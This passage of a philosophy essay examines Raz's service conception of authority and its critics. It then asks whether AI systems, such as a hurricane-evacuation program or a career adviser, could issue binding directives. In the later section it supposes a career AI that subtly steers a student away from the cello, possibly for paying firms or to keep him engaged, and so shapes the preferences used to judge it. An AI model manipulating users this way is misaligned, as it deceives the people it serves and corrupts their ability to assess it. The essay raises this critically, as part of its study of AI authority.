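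The joke is slightly unfair to Raz, because Rawls could follow Nozick's reasoning and say which premise he rejected, and the dog can't. Kirby suspects that Raz really wanted to distinguish people who are responsible for failing to recognise an authority from people who aren't. This distinction has some everyday support. A driver who never looks at road signs still has to keep to the speed limit, because he could have looked. But the breeder did look, and Raz would need a theory of responsibility to explain why the breeder is at fault for what he failed to see.

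Another way out is to separate authority from force. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz says that a government's power can properly extend to people who don't accept its authority. Officials could then confiscate the breeder's birds without having authority over him, just as a private citizen might be justified in stopping an act of cruelty. Kirby points out that, on this view, the state couldn't punish the breeder for breaking the law, because the law never bound him. Oddly, it could punish only people who believed that the ban was binding and held a cockfight anyway, so people would be legally worse off for having a conscience.

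Kirby thinks Raz could make a more principled retreat by dropping the belief requirement. Raz held that people value their capacity for judgement mainly for its purpose, which is to act as reason requires. If the breeder's judgement is mistaken, obeying the law is still the best way for him to act as reason requires. This position is consistent, and it gives the ban authority over everyone. But Raz would have to abandon the principle of autonomy and admit that authority may often conflict with people's own judgement. He would also have no reply to Wolff about the breeder, who has done everything Wolff asks of a responsible person.

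The dilemma is less serious where people agree about what they want. The climber and the guide both want to get home alive, and a sceptical climber can ask about the guide's record. Since Raz thinks authority varies with the person and the subject, he could keep the knowability condition and accept that governments have less authority over dissenters on contested moral questions. That would be a significant concession, because those are the questions on which a perfectionist government differs from other kinds of government.

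### Can anyone know?

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can satisfy the knowability condition even in more favourable cases. She starts from Raz's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. Scientists often accept a theory as a basis for research without believing it. Conversely, someone may believe that a tall ladder is steady but refuse to climb it until he has tested it, because a fall could injure him. According to the normal justification thesis, people do better if they treat an authority's directives as binding. Placani argues that this gives them a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but not necessarily a reason to believe that it is.

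Similarly, a nervous speaker may do better if she assumes that the audience likes her, but that is no evidence that they do. The comparison works only if legitimacy is distinct from the benefits of obeying, as the audience's feelings are distinct from the benefits of assuming them. If an authority is legitimate simply because Raz's conditions hold, evidence that they hold is evidence of its legitimacy. The objection therefore matters most where the conditions are not sufficient for legitimacy, and Raz admitted that they sometimes aren't. In those cases, people could know that the conditions hold without knowing whether they were under authority.

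Placani adds, following Ulrike Heuer, that a false belief can explain an action without justifying it. If the traveller at the port sincerely trusts the charlatans, she may have an excuse for following them, but not a justification.

The independence condition causes a separate problem, because people may be unable to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves. Suppose a school placement office matches children with schools somewhat better than their parents do. Parents also have reason to make this choice themselves, and there may be no fact about which consideration matters more. If there is none, parents can't know whether the office has authority over them. Raz conceded that in some cases it is "undetermined" whether a person is subject to authority, and he called this result uncomfortable. The problem limits how far authority extends, but it doesn't show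 that nobody can ever recognise an authority, because few people would find it hard to decide whether to leave the design of their car's brakes to experts.

Finally, Placani objects that Raz never fully explains "right reason", the standard by which subjects are supposed to tell whether an authority is helping them. People with different values and traditions will apply it differently. They may not know which reasons a directive has excluded, or how much weight the authority gave those reasons. She also cites Margaret Martin, who sees a conflict between two of Raz's demands. To know whether an authority is legitimate, people must keep checking whether it helps them act on their reasons, but the pre-emption thesis requires them to leave many of those reasons to the authority.

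In Placani's main example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from its marina. A member could obey the ban all summer and then consider over the winter whether the board's rules had made the marina run better. Raz can allow this, because exclusionary reasons restrict what she acts on, not what she thinks about. That seems to deal with most of Martin's worry. But the member still needs some idea of what a well-run marina is, and families with small children may have a different idea from racing crews. The two groups could disagree about whether the board had improved anything that summer. More information about the board's record wouldn't settle their disagreement, so they are in the breeder's position on a smaller scale.

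### What is left of autonomy

Raz's account preserves rational self-reliance better than it preserves other forms of autonomy. The climber remains self-reliant as long as she has good grounds for trusting the guide and would stop trusting him if he began to fail. But if the ban binds the breeder, he has a duty to act against his considered judgement, and Raz can protect his self-reliance only by exempting him.

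People can trade personal autonomy for other goods. The sailor gives up much of hers for two years to pay for her son's operation. The independence condition rules out such trades when deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well.

A person who leaves a question to an authority loses, on that question, the moral autonomy Wolff was defending. The guide made the final decision about turning back, however carefully the climber chose him. Raz still gives her a reason not to mind, since the guide was more likely to get it right. Wolff would have to say that people must make the final decision even when they will decide worse than the authority would.

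## Does knowing better give anyone a right to be obeyed?

Suppose the climber ignores the guide's order for everyone to descend, carries on alone and gets home safely. If the guide has the authority Raz ascribes to him, she breached a duty as well as taking a foolish risk. Several critics doubt that being better at something, as the guide is at judging snow, could entitle anyone to obedience.

Raz can't easily give up the duty to obey, because he writes in *The Morality of Freedom* that authorities are legitimate only to the extent that they "are owed a duty of obedience" (quoted in Himma 2007, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*). Himma argues that superior judgement can't create such a duty.

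### Someone who is never wrong

Himma imagines a person who is infallible about morality and only tells people to do what morality requires. If she tells a thief to return a purse, he has a duty to return it, but he already had that duty because the purse belongs to someone else. His duty doesn't come from her order, so her infallibility gives him no content-independent reason to obey. If a perfect judge of morality can't create duties by giving orders, it is hard to see how a government could do so by being somewhat more reliable than its citizens.

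The example is a little unfair to Raz, because useful orders often settle a question that had no fixed answer. Nobody has a duty to drive on the left until a rule or custom requires it. Himma replies that someone who drives on the wrong side does something seriously wrong, but only because other people are following the rule and she may kill one of them. The source of the rule matters only because people follow it. Wolff's passenger took much the same view of the ship's captain.

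This reply doesn't work so well for the arbitrator. Before he ruled, the homeowner had no duty to pay exactly £5,000 for her roof, and another competent arbitrator might have said £4,500. If she now sends £4,500, she puts nobody in danger, yet she seems to have wronged the builder, who is £500 short. It may matter that she had agreed to accept the ruling. But it would be odd for the arbitrator to feel cheated, so perhaps a ruling can create a duty that isn't owed to the arbitrator who made the ruling.

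Himma thinks legitimacy requires more than this, because states punish people who disobey. If a neighbour's daughter steals your bicycle, she has wronged you, but her parents can send her to her room and you can't. Himma explains this by saying that she owes her parents obedience, so by stealing she wronged them too. He thinks a state likewise can't punish its citizens unless they owe it obedience, and they don't owe it that merely because it judges well. His argument relies heavily on the comparison with parents, and one could say instead that parents may punish a child because they are responsible for bringing her up.

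Himma also complains that Raz's test would let a government execute people for parking in front of fire hydrants, as long as the parking rules were sound. This objection is less persuasive because, as Owens notes, Raz regarded the authority to command and the right to coerce as separable. He could therefore say that the soundness of a rule doesn't settle what anyone may do to enforce it.

Himma's most troubling case is an imaginary country called Coercia, where the laws always require exactly what people have reason to do. The officials consider their subjects an inferior race and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. On Himma's reading, Raz's test makes this regime legitimate. Raz's independence condition might stop the officials from regulating marriage, but it probably wouldn't stop them from regulating drains, and they seem to be the wrong people to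 make even an excellent law about drains. The test depends on how good the orders are for the people who follow them, not on how the officials regard those people.

### The wrong kind of reason

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz's test goes wrong by supplying "reasons of the wrong kind". The idea goes back to P. F. Strawson's work on blame. Blaming an innocent man for a fire might usefully make everyone else more careful, but that wouldn't make him guilty. Similarly, Darwall thinks the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't make her one.

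Darwall models authority on an everyday case rather than on government. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he get off, and you can resent it if he doesn't. You can do this because it is your foot, even if he knows more about feet than you do. According to Darwall, anyone with authority over people is always entitled to hold them to account. He agrees with Raz that an authority's directives replace some of the subject's own reasons, but he thinks they do so because the subject is accountable to the authority for complying.

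Star and Delmas explain that Darwall defines authority, valid demands, accountability and the reasons that demands create in terms of one another. He holds that nothing outside this circle, such as a person's expertise, can establish anything inside it. He doesn't mind the circularity, but it means his diagnosis won't persuade people who don't already accept his view of authority. This makes his counterexamples more important, since someone could find them convincing without accepting the theory.

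McBride quotes the best-known example, which Darwall gave in 2010. Darwall supposes that he has prudential reasons to save for retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or other people. A financial expert would manage the money better than he would, so he would do best to follow her directives. Choosing for himself isn't valuable enough to outweigh that benefit. Raz's conditions therefore seem to hold. Yet if Darwall ignores the expert and buys a boat, he has been imprudent but owes her no explanation.

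### Raz's reply and what it costs

Raz replied the same year. He agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that she passes his test. Once she tells Darwall which fund to choose, he can believe her because she is an expert. He then knows as well as she does which fund to choose if he is going to invest, so she no longer knows better than he does what he should do.

McBride finds two principles behind this reply. The first is that an expert fails Raz's test on a question if her client also knows the answer once she has given her instruction. The second is that she has authority only if the client can know that she knows better. The first depends on the second being met, because Darwall cannot learn the answer from her instruction alone unless he can tell that she is an expert. Each time a new question comes up, her answer removes the advantage that might have given her authority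 over it. McBride does not judge whether this reasoning succeeds.

This point deals with the retirement case, but it also seems to apply to the mountain guide. When he orders everyone down, the climber can take his word that the slope is dangerous. She then knows what she needs to know, and his order has done no more than good advice would have. Raz himself generalised the point, saying that an instruction fails the test when the only reason to think it correct is that it represents an expert's view about what would be good to do.

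Raz exempted instructions that coordinate people or make a vague boundary precise. The guide might therefore still have authority over who ropes up with whom, or over what counts as too late to go on. A food safety agency might have authority over the permitted dose of a preservative, if there is no exact dose at which it becomes dangerous. But if the agency merely knows that a batch of cheese is contaminated, it would have only theoretical authority. This is a large retreat, since superior knowledge had looked like the most obvious way to pass the test. By 2010, Raz seems to have thought that knowing better is not enough by itself.

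McBride's version of the reply may go further than Raz needed. The injured runner benefits from her coach's steadier will even if they both know how long she must rest. By McBride's principle, though, the coach fails the test because he knows no more than she does. Raz's own statement allows for the coach's authority, because his decision can help the runner even when his expertise doesn't.

### Why Star and Delmas side with Raz

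Star and Delmas try to undermine the intuition that Darwall relies on. They suggest that people recoil from the idea of experts having authority over other adults because hardly anyone really knows what is best for another adult. In one of the disputed cases, a man at a cooking class ignores his teacher's instructions. Suppose the teacher has complete knowledge of what is best for him, and he has good grounds for believing that she does. Star and Delmas think she would then be a genuine authority whom he ought to follow, even if nobody should blame him for refusing. (They add that such a teacher would often know he should make his own mistakes, and would tell him so.)

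A defender of Darwall might say that a teacher or life coach has authority only because the student hired them. Star and Delmas consider a stranger who has secretly gathered very accurate information about you and gives you a life-changing directive. He may know as much as a coach you hired, but he seems to have no authority. They reply that Raz can explain the difference without mentioning contracts, because you have well-grounded trust in the coach and none in the stranger.

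To test their explanation, suppose the stranger proves that he has directed a hundred people much like you and that nearly all of them did better as a result. You now have good reason to trust him, so Star and Delmas seem committed to saying that he can order you to bed at ten. Many people would still tell him to mind his own business, and the missing contract explains that reaction better than a lack of trust does.

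Star and Delmas also defend Raz partly by expecting less of authority. They even accept that an alarm clock with a recorded voice could have practical authority over a sleeper, if following it helped her act on her reasons. Darwall had used the clock as another counterexample, since nobody is answerable to a clock. If authority requires only that someone ought to follow a directive, Star and Delmas are probably right that Darwall's examples don't refute Raz's test. But passing the test doesn't show that anyone has a right to be obeyed. Raz rejected Darwall's view that authority includes a standing to hold people to account, but he took his own subject to be the power to impose new duties, so he would still need to explain why the sleeper has a duty to get up.

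### A relationship both sides can enter

Strangers sometimes walk up to smokers in the street and say "Stop smoking!" The strangers are right about smoking, and the smokers would be better off obeying. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, says a common response is "Just who do you think you are?" Smokers can say this without disputing the medical evidence.

Adams thinks that Raz looked at authority too much from the subject's side. A command also places one person above another and demands that the subordinate become vulnerable to the commander's choices, so the commander's position needs justifying too. On this account, one person has authority over another only if four things are true:

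- The subject already has a duty serious enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commander than by using her own judgement. This is essentially Raz's test, applied only to duties.
- The commander understands what commanding involves and accepts responsibility for it.
- The commander is trustworthy, which takes both competence and a commitment to the right reasons.

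Adams illustrates this with two friends, one of them a doctor, who find badly injured hikers far from help. When the doctor tells her friend what to do, he has to do it whatever he thinks of the treatment, because lives are at stake and she is a well-meaning expert. But suppose she is mainly interested in studying hiking injuries. Adams says she then has no authority, even though she knows just as much medicine. The friend should check her instructions as best he can and treat them as information from someone who may mislead him.

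The retirement expert lacks authority for a simpler reason: Darwall has no duty to follow the best investment plan. He could create such a duty by signing a contract to do as she says. Adams therefore gives consent a larger role than Raz does, since consent can create the duty that authority requires.

On this view, someone who gives excellent orders but refuses to take responsibility for them also lacks authority. Adams answers the objection that she is only a bad commander by comparing her to parents, who lose their powers over a child if they abuse the child. The comparison is convincing for serious abuse, but less convincing for a doctor who will do everything she can for the hikers but won't accept the blame if one dies. Her friend could hardly stop bandaging them because of that. Adams would presumably say that he must still help the hikers, and that following her instructions is the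 best way to do it. But then it is unclear what difference her lack of authority makes to him.

Unlike Himma, Adams doesn't think people must owe their obedience to the authority itself. If the friend ignores the doctor and a hiker dies, he has wronged the hiker but may not have wronged the doctor.

### Control that is worth having

On another account, the person in charge needn't know better. Viehoff's draft paper *Authority and Control* (2025) describes someone with ALS, a disease that has left her unable to move her body. She can act on her surroundings only by telling somebody else what to do. If she wants the chair by the window, it doesn't matter whether her helper has better taste in furniture. Being in control is valuable for her, and if obeying her is little trouble for him, he may have good enough reason to let her orders settle what he does.

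Viehoff generalises from cases like this. One person normally has authority over another when it is valuable for her to control his actions just by telling him what to do, he has reason to help realise that value, and nothing defeats that reason. The control can benefit anyone, including third parties. For example, a head chef must be able to tell the sous-chef to poach the fish instead of frying it, because the dishes have to work together as a menu. She couldn't plan the menu if he cooked whatever he thought best, even if each of his dishes was good.

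A cook who follows only the orders he agrees with weakens the chef's control, even on evenings when he turns out to be right. This is a good explanation of why mistaken orders can bind. Raz had to argue that the cook can't tell which orders are mistaken. Viehoff can add that it is valuable for the chef to be able to rely on the cook.

So the person in charge must hold a position that makes her control worth having, as well as judging well or sometimes instead of it. The chef holds such a position because someone has to plan the whole menu. An impartial friend might hold one when two people quarrel over treasure they have found, even if she decides exactly as one of them would have.

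As for the retirement expert, Viehoff says an investor isn't rationally required to maximise his returns. He might avoid companies he disapproves of, or buy a few shares in his favourite football club. Any authority the expert has is therefore optional, and lasts only while the investor lets her decide. Viehoff compares her to the coach of an amateur football team. A player who chooses to fit into the team's system must defend when the coach tells him to, but he may choose to play as an individualist instead, and then the coach's orders no longer bind him.

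Authority of this kind is much less than a right to be obeyed. Viehoff denies that it requires a duty of obedience, or any moral duty. In an example of David Estlund's, a dictator's child gives orders to the ministers, and the dictator kills ten innocent people whenever they disobey. Viehoff says that even this child has authority, because the child's orders settle what the ministers ought to do, but that the arrangement is morally objectionable and the ministers have a complaint against it. Darwall would surely say that the child has power over the ministers but no authority.

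### Who answers for what was done?

Owens doubts that an authority's greater wisdom can completely soothe the "sting of command". Employers who are entitled to give orders often prefer to ask, which suggests they know about the sting. The sting doesn't seem to come from having fewer options. An adult forbidden to brush his teeth more than twice a day would lose almost nothing, but he would still object.

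According to Owens, people act freely when they are answerable for what they do, and a binding command takes this away. Suppose an officer asks a soldier to confiscate a car, and the soldier agrees. If the army didn't need the car after all, the owner can blame both of them. But if the officer orders the soldier to take it, and he obeys, the owner should complain to the officer. The soldier may regret what he had to do, but he has no reason to feel guilty or ask for forgiveness. He may even be relieved that the decision wasn't his.

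Owens thinks commands differ from other ways of binding people because they transfer responsibility to the person who gives them. A cab driver who has promised to take someone home must answer for making the trip, whereas a chauffeur whose employer orders him to make the same trip can refer complaints to the employer. If promises also transferred responsibility, people could escape blame for almost anything by promising to do it.

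The transfer has limits. The soldier must still make sure that the order came from his officer, is within the officer's remit and isn't unconscionable, since "just obeying orders" doesn't excuse an atrocity. He is also responsible for any choice the order left to him, such as which car to take.

Even so, Owens contradicts Wolff. Wolff thinks a soldier who fires on command remains responsible for firing, while Owens thinks a soldier who obeys a binding order isn't responsible for obeying it. Both would hold a soldier responsible for committing an atrocity under orders, but only Wolff would hold him responsible for needlessly confiscating a car under orders. Wolff also objects that people under command fail to take the responsibility they still have, whereas Owens objects that they lose it. Adams disagrees with both, holding that a commander becomes responsible for what her subordinates do,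 but that this doesn't necessarily make them less responsible.

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility can move from one person to another in this way. Blame seems to depend on what a person knew and why he acted, and an officer can't change either by making a declaration. Owens replies that competent people must always answer for what they have done, but that "someone else has to justify it" can be a good answer. This seems fair to the soldier but a little unfair to the owner, who may feel that he owes her at least an apology for taking her car when he believed nobody needed it. On Adams's view, she could blame both the soldier and the officer.

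Owens thinks a commander has to bear responsibility for what other people do on her orders. He doesn't say what gives her the power to issue binding orders, and he thinks she could have that power without having a right to be obeyed.

### What Raz would keep

If the objection succeeds, Raz has still shown that it can be rational to follow someone else's directives, and even to stop acting on one's own opinion about the merits. That part of his argument doesn't depend on anyone having a right to be obeyed. His test can also remain one condition of authority among others, as it does for Adams. Where people already have serious duties, the test helps identify whose instructions they should follow to fulfil them.

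Raz could no longer infer that the climber has a duty to obey the guide from the fact that she would do better to follow him. If she went on alone and got home safely, she would owe the guide no apology, unless she had agreed to follow his orders or had put the rest of the party at risk by leaving. Wolff could accept what remained of Raz's theory and still be a philosophical anarchist.

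## Could a more competent AI give a person binding directives?

The guide, the arbitrator and the harbour board are all people, but some AI systems now outperform human experts at tasks on which lives depend. If such a system could do for someone what the guide does for the climber, she might have a duty to follow its directives. Wolff wrote in 1970 and Raz built his account around human authorities, so the conclusions about AI below are inferences from their arguments.

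### A storm and a career

Google DeepMind has an AI model that forecasts the paths of hurricanes. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, its track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days ahead, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). This was the second year in a row that the model beat the center at most forecast ranges. The two forecast storm strength about equally well.

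The center's forecasters consult the model before they publish, so this isn't quite a comparison of machine and human. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center added the model that year to some of the blended forecasts its staff work from. Still, the model can be right when other models are wrong. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October, conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

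The model only forecasts storms, and people decide who has to leave. But suppose a county connected it to a program that issued evacuation orders. On a sunny Tuesday, a woman who has lived below the coast road for thirty years gets a message telling her to leave by noon the next day. She thinks the storm will miss.

Suppose, by contrast, that an AI system replaces the school counsellor of the student who wants to play the cello. It has his marks, essays and practice diary, and it predicts better than any counsellor how people will get on in different jobs. It directs him to become an engineer.

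### Submitting to something without a will

Wolff says that an autonomous person is not "subject to the will of another", and the evacuation program presumably has no will. He also says that authority "resides in persons" and that a duty to obey is owed to them. On that view, the message isn't a command, and a woman who acts on it is using an instrument, as a sailor uses a barometer.

That would be strange, because someone who refused on principle to take orders from a ship's captain could take the same orders from a loudspeaker if no person was giving them.

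Usually, though, there are people behind the order. The county chose to install the program, and someone decided how much danger would trigger an order. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, considers when an automated system is only a tool of the people who deploy it. If they programmed the rules it applies, or can effectively control it, they have the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and at too large a scale for them to control, then perhaps the system itself has power. A program with a trigger set by the county looks like a tool, so the woman who obeys it is submitting to the county, as she does when she stops at a red light.

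The career adviser may be different, since Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. But as Wolff's example of the thief shows, exercising power over people is not the same as having authority over them.

Wolff's example of the explorer suggests that the woman could forfeit her autonomy even if nobody were behind the program. The explorer's listeners have to take his word about the lake, but he doesn't give them orders or impose his will on them. If they also took his word about their duties, they would fall short of Wolff's standard simply because they hadn't judged the matter themselves. By the same reasoning, a person can forfeit her autonomy to something that has no will if she accepts its output about what she ought to do without judging for herself.

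People can read a thermometer without giving up any autonomy. A father who sees that his daughter's temperature is 39 degrees still has to decide whether to call a doctor. The order to leave by noon already contains the decision. The woman could keep her autonomy by treating the order as evidence that the sea will reach her house and leaving for that reason, as Wolff's passenger took account of the captain. But the order is poor evidence because it combines a forecast with somebody's view of how much risk is too much, and she can't separate the two. The forecast alone would be more useful to her.

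If she leaves just because she is told to, Wolff would probably treat her like the doctor's patient, who reasonably gives up his autonomy on one subject. She wants to survive, and the program has only chosen the means. The student who becomes an engineer on the system's orders gives up much more. A career shapes what a person cares about as well as how he gets it, so the student comes close to letting something else determine the principles he lives by, which Wolff condemned.

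### Better than whom?

Raz would first ask whether the woman would conform better to her reasons by following the program than by not following it. The 30% figure doesn't answer that, because it compares the model with professional forecasters, and both would easily forecast better than she could by looking at a blue sky. But if county officials already issue sensible orders, she could follow those, and the program's directives would have to be better to give her a reason to follow it instead.

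A more competent AI might give a person binding directives by giving people more time. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model can provide an extra day of warning, which could matter a great deal in a county that needs two days to evacuate its coast.

More accurate forecasts don't guarantee better orders, however. A computer model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next, six or twelve hours later. Lowry explains that human forecasters prefer to adjust gradually, and that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency because people have to plan evacuations around what it publishes. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were substantially smaller than anyone else's, but its early forecasts changed far more between runs than the center's.

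Suppose the program issued a new order after every run. It might tell the woman to leave on Tuesday evening, to go home on Wednesday morning, and to leave again that night, when the roads were full. Even if each order followed from the best forecast available at the time, she would do worse than a neighbour who listened to slower and less accurate officials. Engineers could presumably make the orders steadier, but a good record at forecasting storm tracks wouldn't show that they had succeeded.

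### Proofs, storms and research proposals

A system can be superb at one thing and poor at something that looks closely related. Lowry reports that in 2025 the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was about as promising as DeepMind's at forecasting where hurricanes would go. At forecasting how strong they would be, it did worse than a simple estimate from past climate. (Its developers have since introduced a correction.)

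AI's competence differs even more between mathematics and research planning. In November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Yet when *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, the best model agreed with experts on only 60% of 92 pairs. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and the paper's estimate for a human was 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

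Agreement with experts isn't the same as being right, and the experts may share some prejudices. But *IdeaTaste* (2026) points to the same conclusion using a different method. It had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. It also asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so those ideas probably weren't brilliant ones that researchers had missed.

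The result on presentation gives laypeople reason for caution, because they often have little but presentation to go on. A student who receives a fluent, well-organised case for engineering may take its presentation as a sign of good judgement about careers.

The gap may exist partly because a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a research plan that way. Choosing a career seems more like choosing a research project than like proving a theorem. This doesn't prevent an AI from having authority on Raz's account, since he thinks an authority can be legitimate on some matters and not others. But a system needs a separate case for each matter, and its success with prime numbers is not evidence about whether the student should give up the cello.

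### What the order is based on

To satisfy Raz's dependence thesis, the program would have to base its orders on the residents' own reasons, and a forecast supplies only some of those. According to eNCA, DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for a single storm. Suppose the sea reaches the woman's street in 100 of them, and that this means she has a 10% chance of being flooded. Let *c* be what leaving would cost her, and *L* what she would lose if she stayed and the water came. If nothing else matters, she should leave when the probability *p* of a flood satisfies

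*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

If a flood would be twenty times as bad for her as leaving, she should leave whenever the risk is above 5%, so she should leave now. The man next door is bedridden and needs oxygen, and moving him is dangerous in itself. If a flood would be only five times as bad for him as leaving, his threshold is 20%, so he should stay, even though the forecast is the same for both of them.

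No weather model can supply *c* or *L*, so whoever designs the program has to choose them. A company that fears lawsuits over drownings more than complaints about wasted journeys might set the trigger for an order at 1%. A county that lost a week's tourist trade to a false alarm last year might set it at 30%. In either case the order would rest partly on the company's or county's own reasons, and the woman couldn't tell that without seeing the trigger.

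Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's conditions to the algorithms that governments use to make decisions, and asks what each system is trained to optimise. Programmers may also encode the wrong rules, or let a system learn from biased or incomplete data. One of Cyr's examples of missing data contrasts people who use public assistance with people who have private insurance. An evacuation program might have a similar gap. If it learned about residents' health from public clinic records, it would have a record of the neighbour's oxygen only if he went to one of those clinics.

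It is also unclear whether a program can base its orders on reasons at all. Kirby's version of the condition requires a command to come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh its subjects' reasons, and it is doubtful that the program attempts anything. If that disqualifies it, the designers could still have made the attempt, since they may have thought hard about bedridden residents when they set the trigger. The order would then be theirs, or the county's. A looser reading would require only that the orders respond properly to people's reasons. This fits Raz's purpose quite well, because a bedridden man gains nothing from an official who tries to take account of his oxygen and fails.

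The same worry applies more strongly to the career system. If engineering firms pay its developer for every recruit, or if the developer trained it to keep students talking, it might give excellent reasons for advice it would have given even without them.

### Where accuracy doesn't help

The two cases differ most clearly on the independence condition. On the night of a storm, most people have far more reason to get out alive than to work out for themselves whether to go. But a man of ninety may prefer to risk dying in the house he built rather than spend a week on a gymnasium floor. If so, deciding for himself may matter more than his safety, at least if staying doesn't endanger a rescue crew.

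The student has a much stronger claim to decide than the system does, just as he did against the human counsellor, and making the system more accurate wouldn't weaken that claim. If it could perfectly predict his satisfaction at forty, it would be worth listening to, and he might be foolish to ignore it, but it would still be giving him advice.

Within the career he chooses, he can take orders with little threat to his autonomy. Once he has decided to be a cellist, a system that monitors the strain on his left hand might order him to stop practising after three hours. The order serves an aim he already has, he is likely to misjudge the strain on his tendons when a concert is near, and little of value depends on his deciding for himself when to stop.

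Cyr draws a similar distinction between functional authorities, which help people achieve their ends, and existential ones. He argues that some decisions need to be ours, or to be made by a responsible moral agent who has taken their meaning seriously, more than they need to be right. He thinks people make an issue existential by treating it as existential. Raz would disagree, because he thinks people can be mistaken about what they should decide for themselves. But both would agree about the student, and Cyr's version adds that even when someone else may decide for a person, the decider may have to be able to understand what the decision means.

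### What she can check

Raz's knowability condition is relatively easy to meet for storm forecasts. Within days, everyone can see where the hurricane went, and meteorologists compare each model's forecasts with what happened. The woman can look up the results or rely on people who have.

She can't find out how the model works, and neither can the experts. Lowry told Meszaros that forecasters don't know why AI models get a forecast right or wrong. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy finds this a little uncomfortable, but it is compatible with Raz's account. Kirby quotes Raz's remark that people may come to acknowledge an authority "from reflection on concrete events", without being able to say exactly what convinced them, and many climbers trust a guide in this way.

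Opacity matters more when something changes. If a guide is ill, the climber may hear it in his voice, whereas AI systems, as Lange points out, don't hesitate or show self-doubt. The model might produce a bad forecast for a storm unlike those it was trained on, and that forecast would look just like a good one. The center's specialists deal with this by judging which models suit a given storm and blending them. The woman can't do that, so she can reasonably trust the model only as the specialists use it.

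She also needs to know which model it is. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports large differences between DeepMind's model and its AI competitors on Isaias. If a message attributes a flood forecast only to "AI", she is in much the same position as the traveller at the port, who couldn't tell the epidemiologists from the charlatans. And the dilemma Kirby put to Raz about dissenters arises again if a resident studies the record carefully and still distrusts it.

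The student has hardly anything to check, because he has only one life, the results take decades to appear, and he will never find out how he would have done as a cellist. The developer could publish figures on how satisfied its former users are, but those also have a problem, discussed below.

Suppose the woman does know enough. Raz compared following an authority with relying on "technical devices", and AI looks like the ideal example, since it would be both a device and an authority. If she has examined the program's record and decided to follow the program, she has relied on her own judgement in the way Raz described.

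But the remark supports AI authority less than it seems to. Raz was reassuring people that authority threatens self-reliance no more than a device does. He wasn't saying that devices have authority, and nobody has a duty to obey a compass. So even if the program passes every test so far, it might only be useful to follow, as a compass is, without anyone having a duty to obey it.

### When the system influences the evidence

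Suppose the student talks to the career system every evening for two years. Its replies are warm about his physics but only polite about his cello playing. He gradually loses interest in the cello. At thirty he says in a survey that he is glad he became an engineer, and the developer counts him as a success.

The engineer might have been just as happy working as an accountant if the system had steered him that way. Suppose 90% of the people it directs into the right career end up content and, because of its influence, so do 90% of those it directs into the wrong one. His contentment is then equally likely whether or not the system chose well, so it isn't evidence that it did. Without that influence, perhaps only 45% of the second group would be content, and his contentment would double the odds that the system had chosen well.

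Lazar counts shaping people's beliefs and desires among the main ways of exercising power over them, along with affecting their interests and changing their options. Lange warns that AI systems can shape what users see and believe without their noticing. Applying this to Raz's test goes a step further, but the result is worrying, because people have to use their own beliefs and preferences to judge whether an authority serves them, and the AI may have shaped both.

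Given Raz's realism about reasons, false beliefs can't make an authority legitimate. If the system persuades the student that he is flourishing when he isn't, it only appears to pass the test. Preferences are a harder case because, on Raz's account, commitments create new reasons. Once the student has committed himself to engineering, he has real reasons to continue, which the system helped to create.

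The normal justification thesis counts only reasons that apply to a person apart from the authority's directives. Most of the system's influence on the person came before it directed him to do anything, so this restriction does not exclude the reasons produced by that influence. To exclude them, the thesis would have to disregard any reason that the system's earlier influence produced.

That may be too strict, since parents and teachers also shape what children want, and we don't think they all lose their authority as a result. But children usually have several adults around them who disagree with one another, and friends who don't take those adults seriously. One AI system might talk to millions of students, and Lazar points out that a tiny influence on each of many people can add up to a large one. A fairer test would rely on evidence the system hasn't influenced. For example, the student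 could write down at sixteen what he wants from his life, and read it ten years later with a friend who never used the system.

The evacuation program has much less opportunity to mislead people in this way. What it tells them can't change the hurricane's course, and the woman can check afterward whether seawater left a mark on her kitchen wall.

### Doctors and chatbot users

An authority can also start to look better because its followers get worse. The climber gained 20 days in a hundred by following the guide. If years of following him lowered her own score from 70 to 60, she would gain 30 days by following him, even though he hadn't improved.

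A study of colonoscopies suggests that skills can fade quite quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

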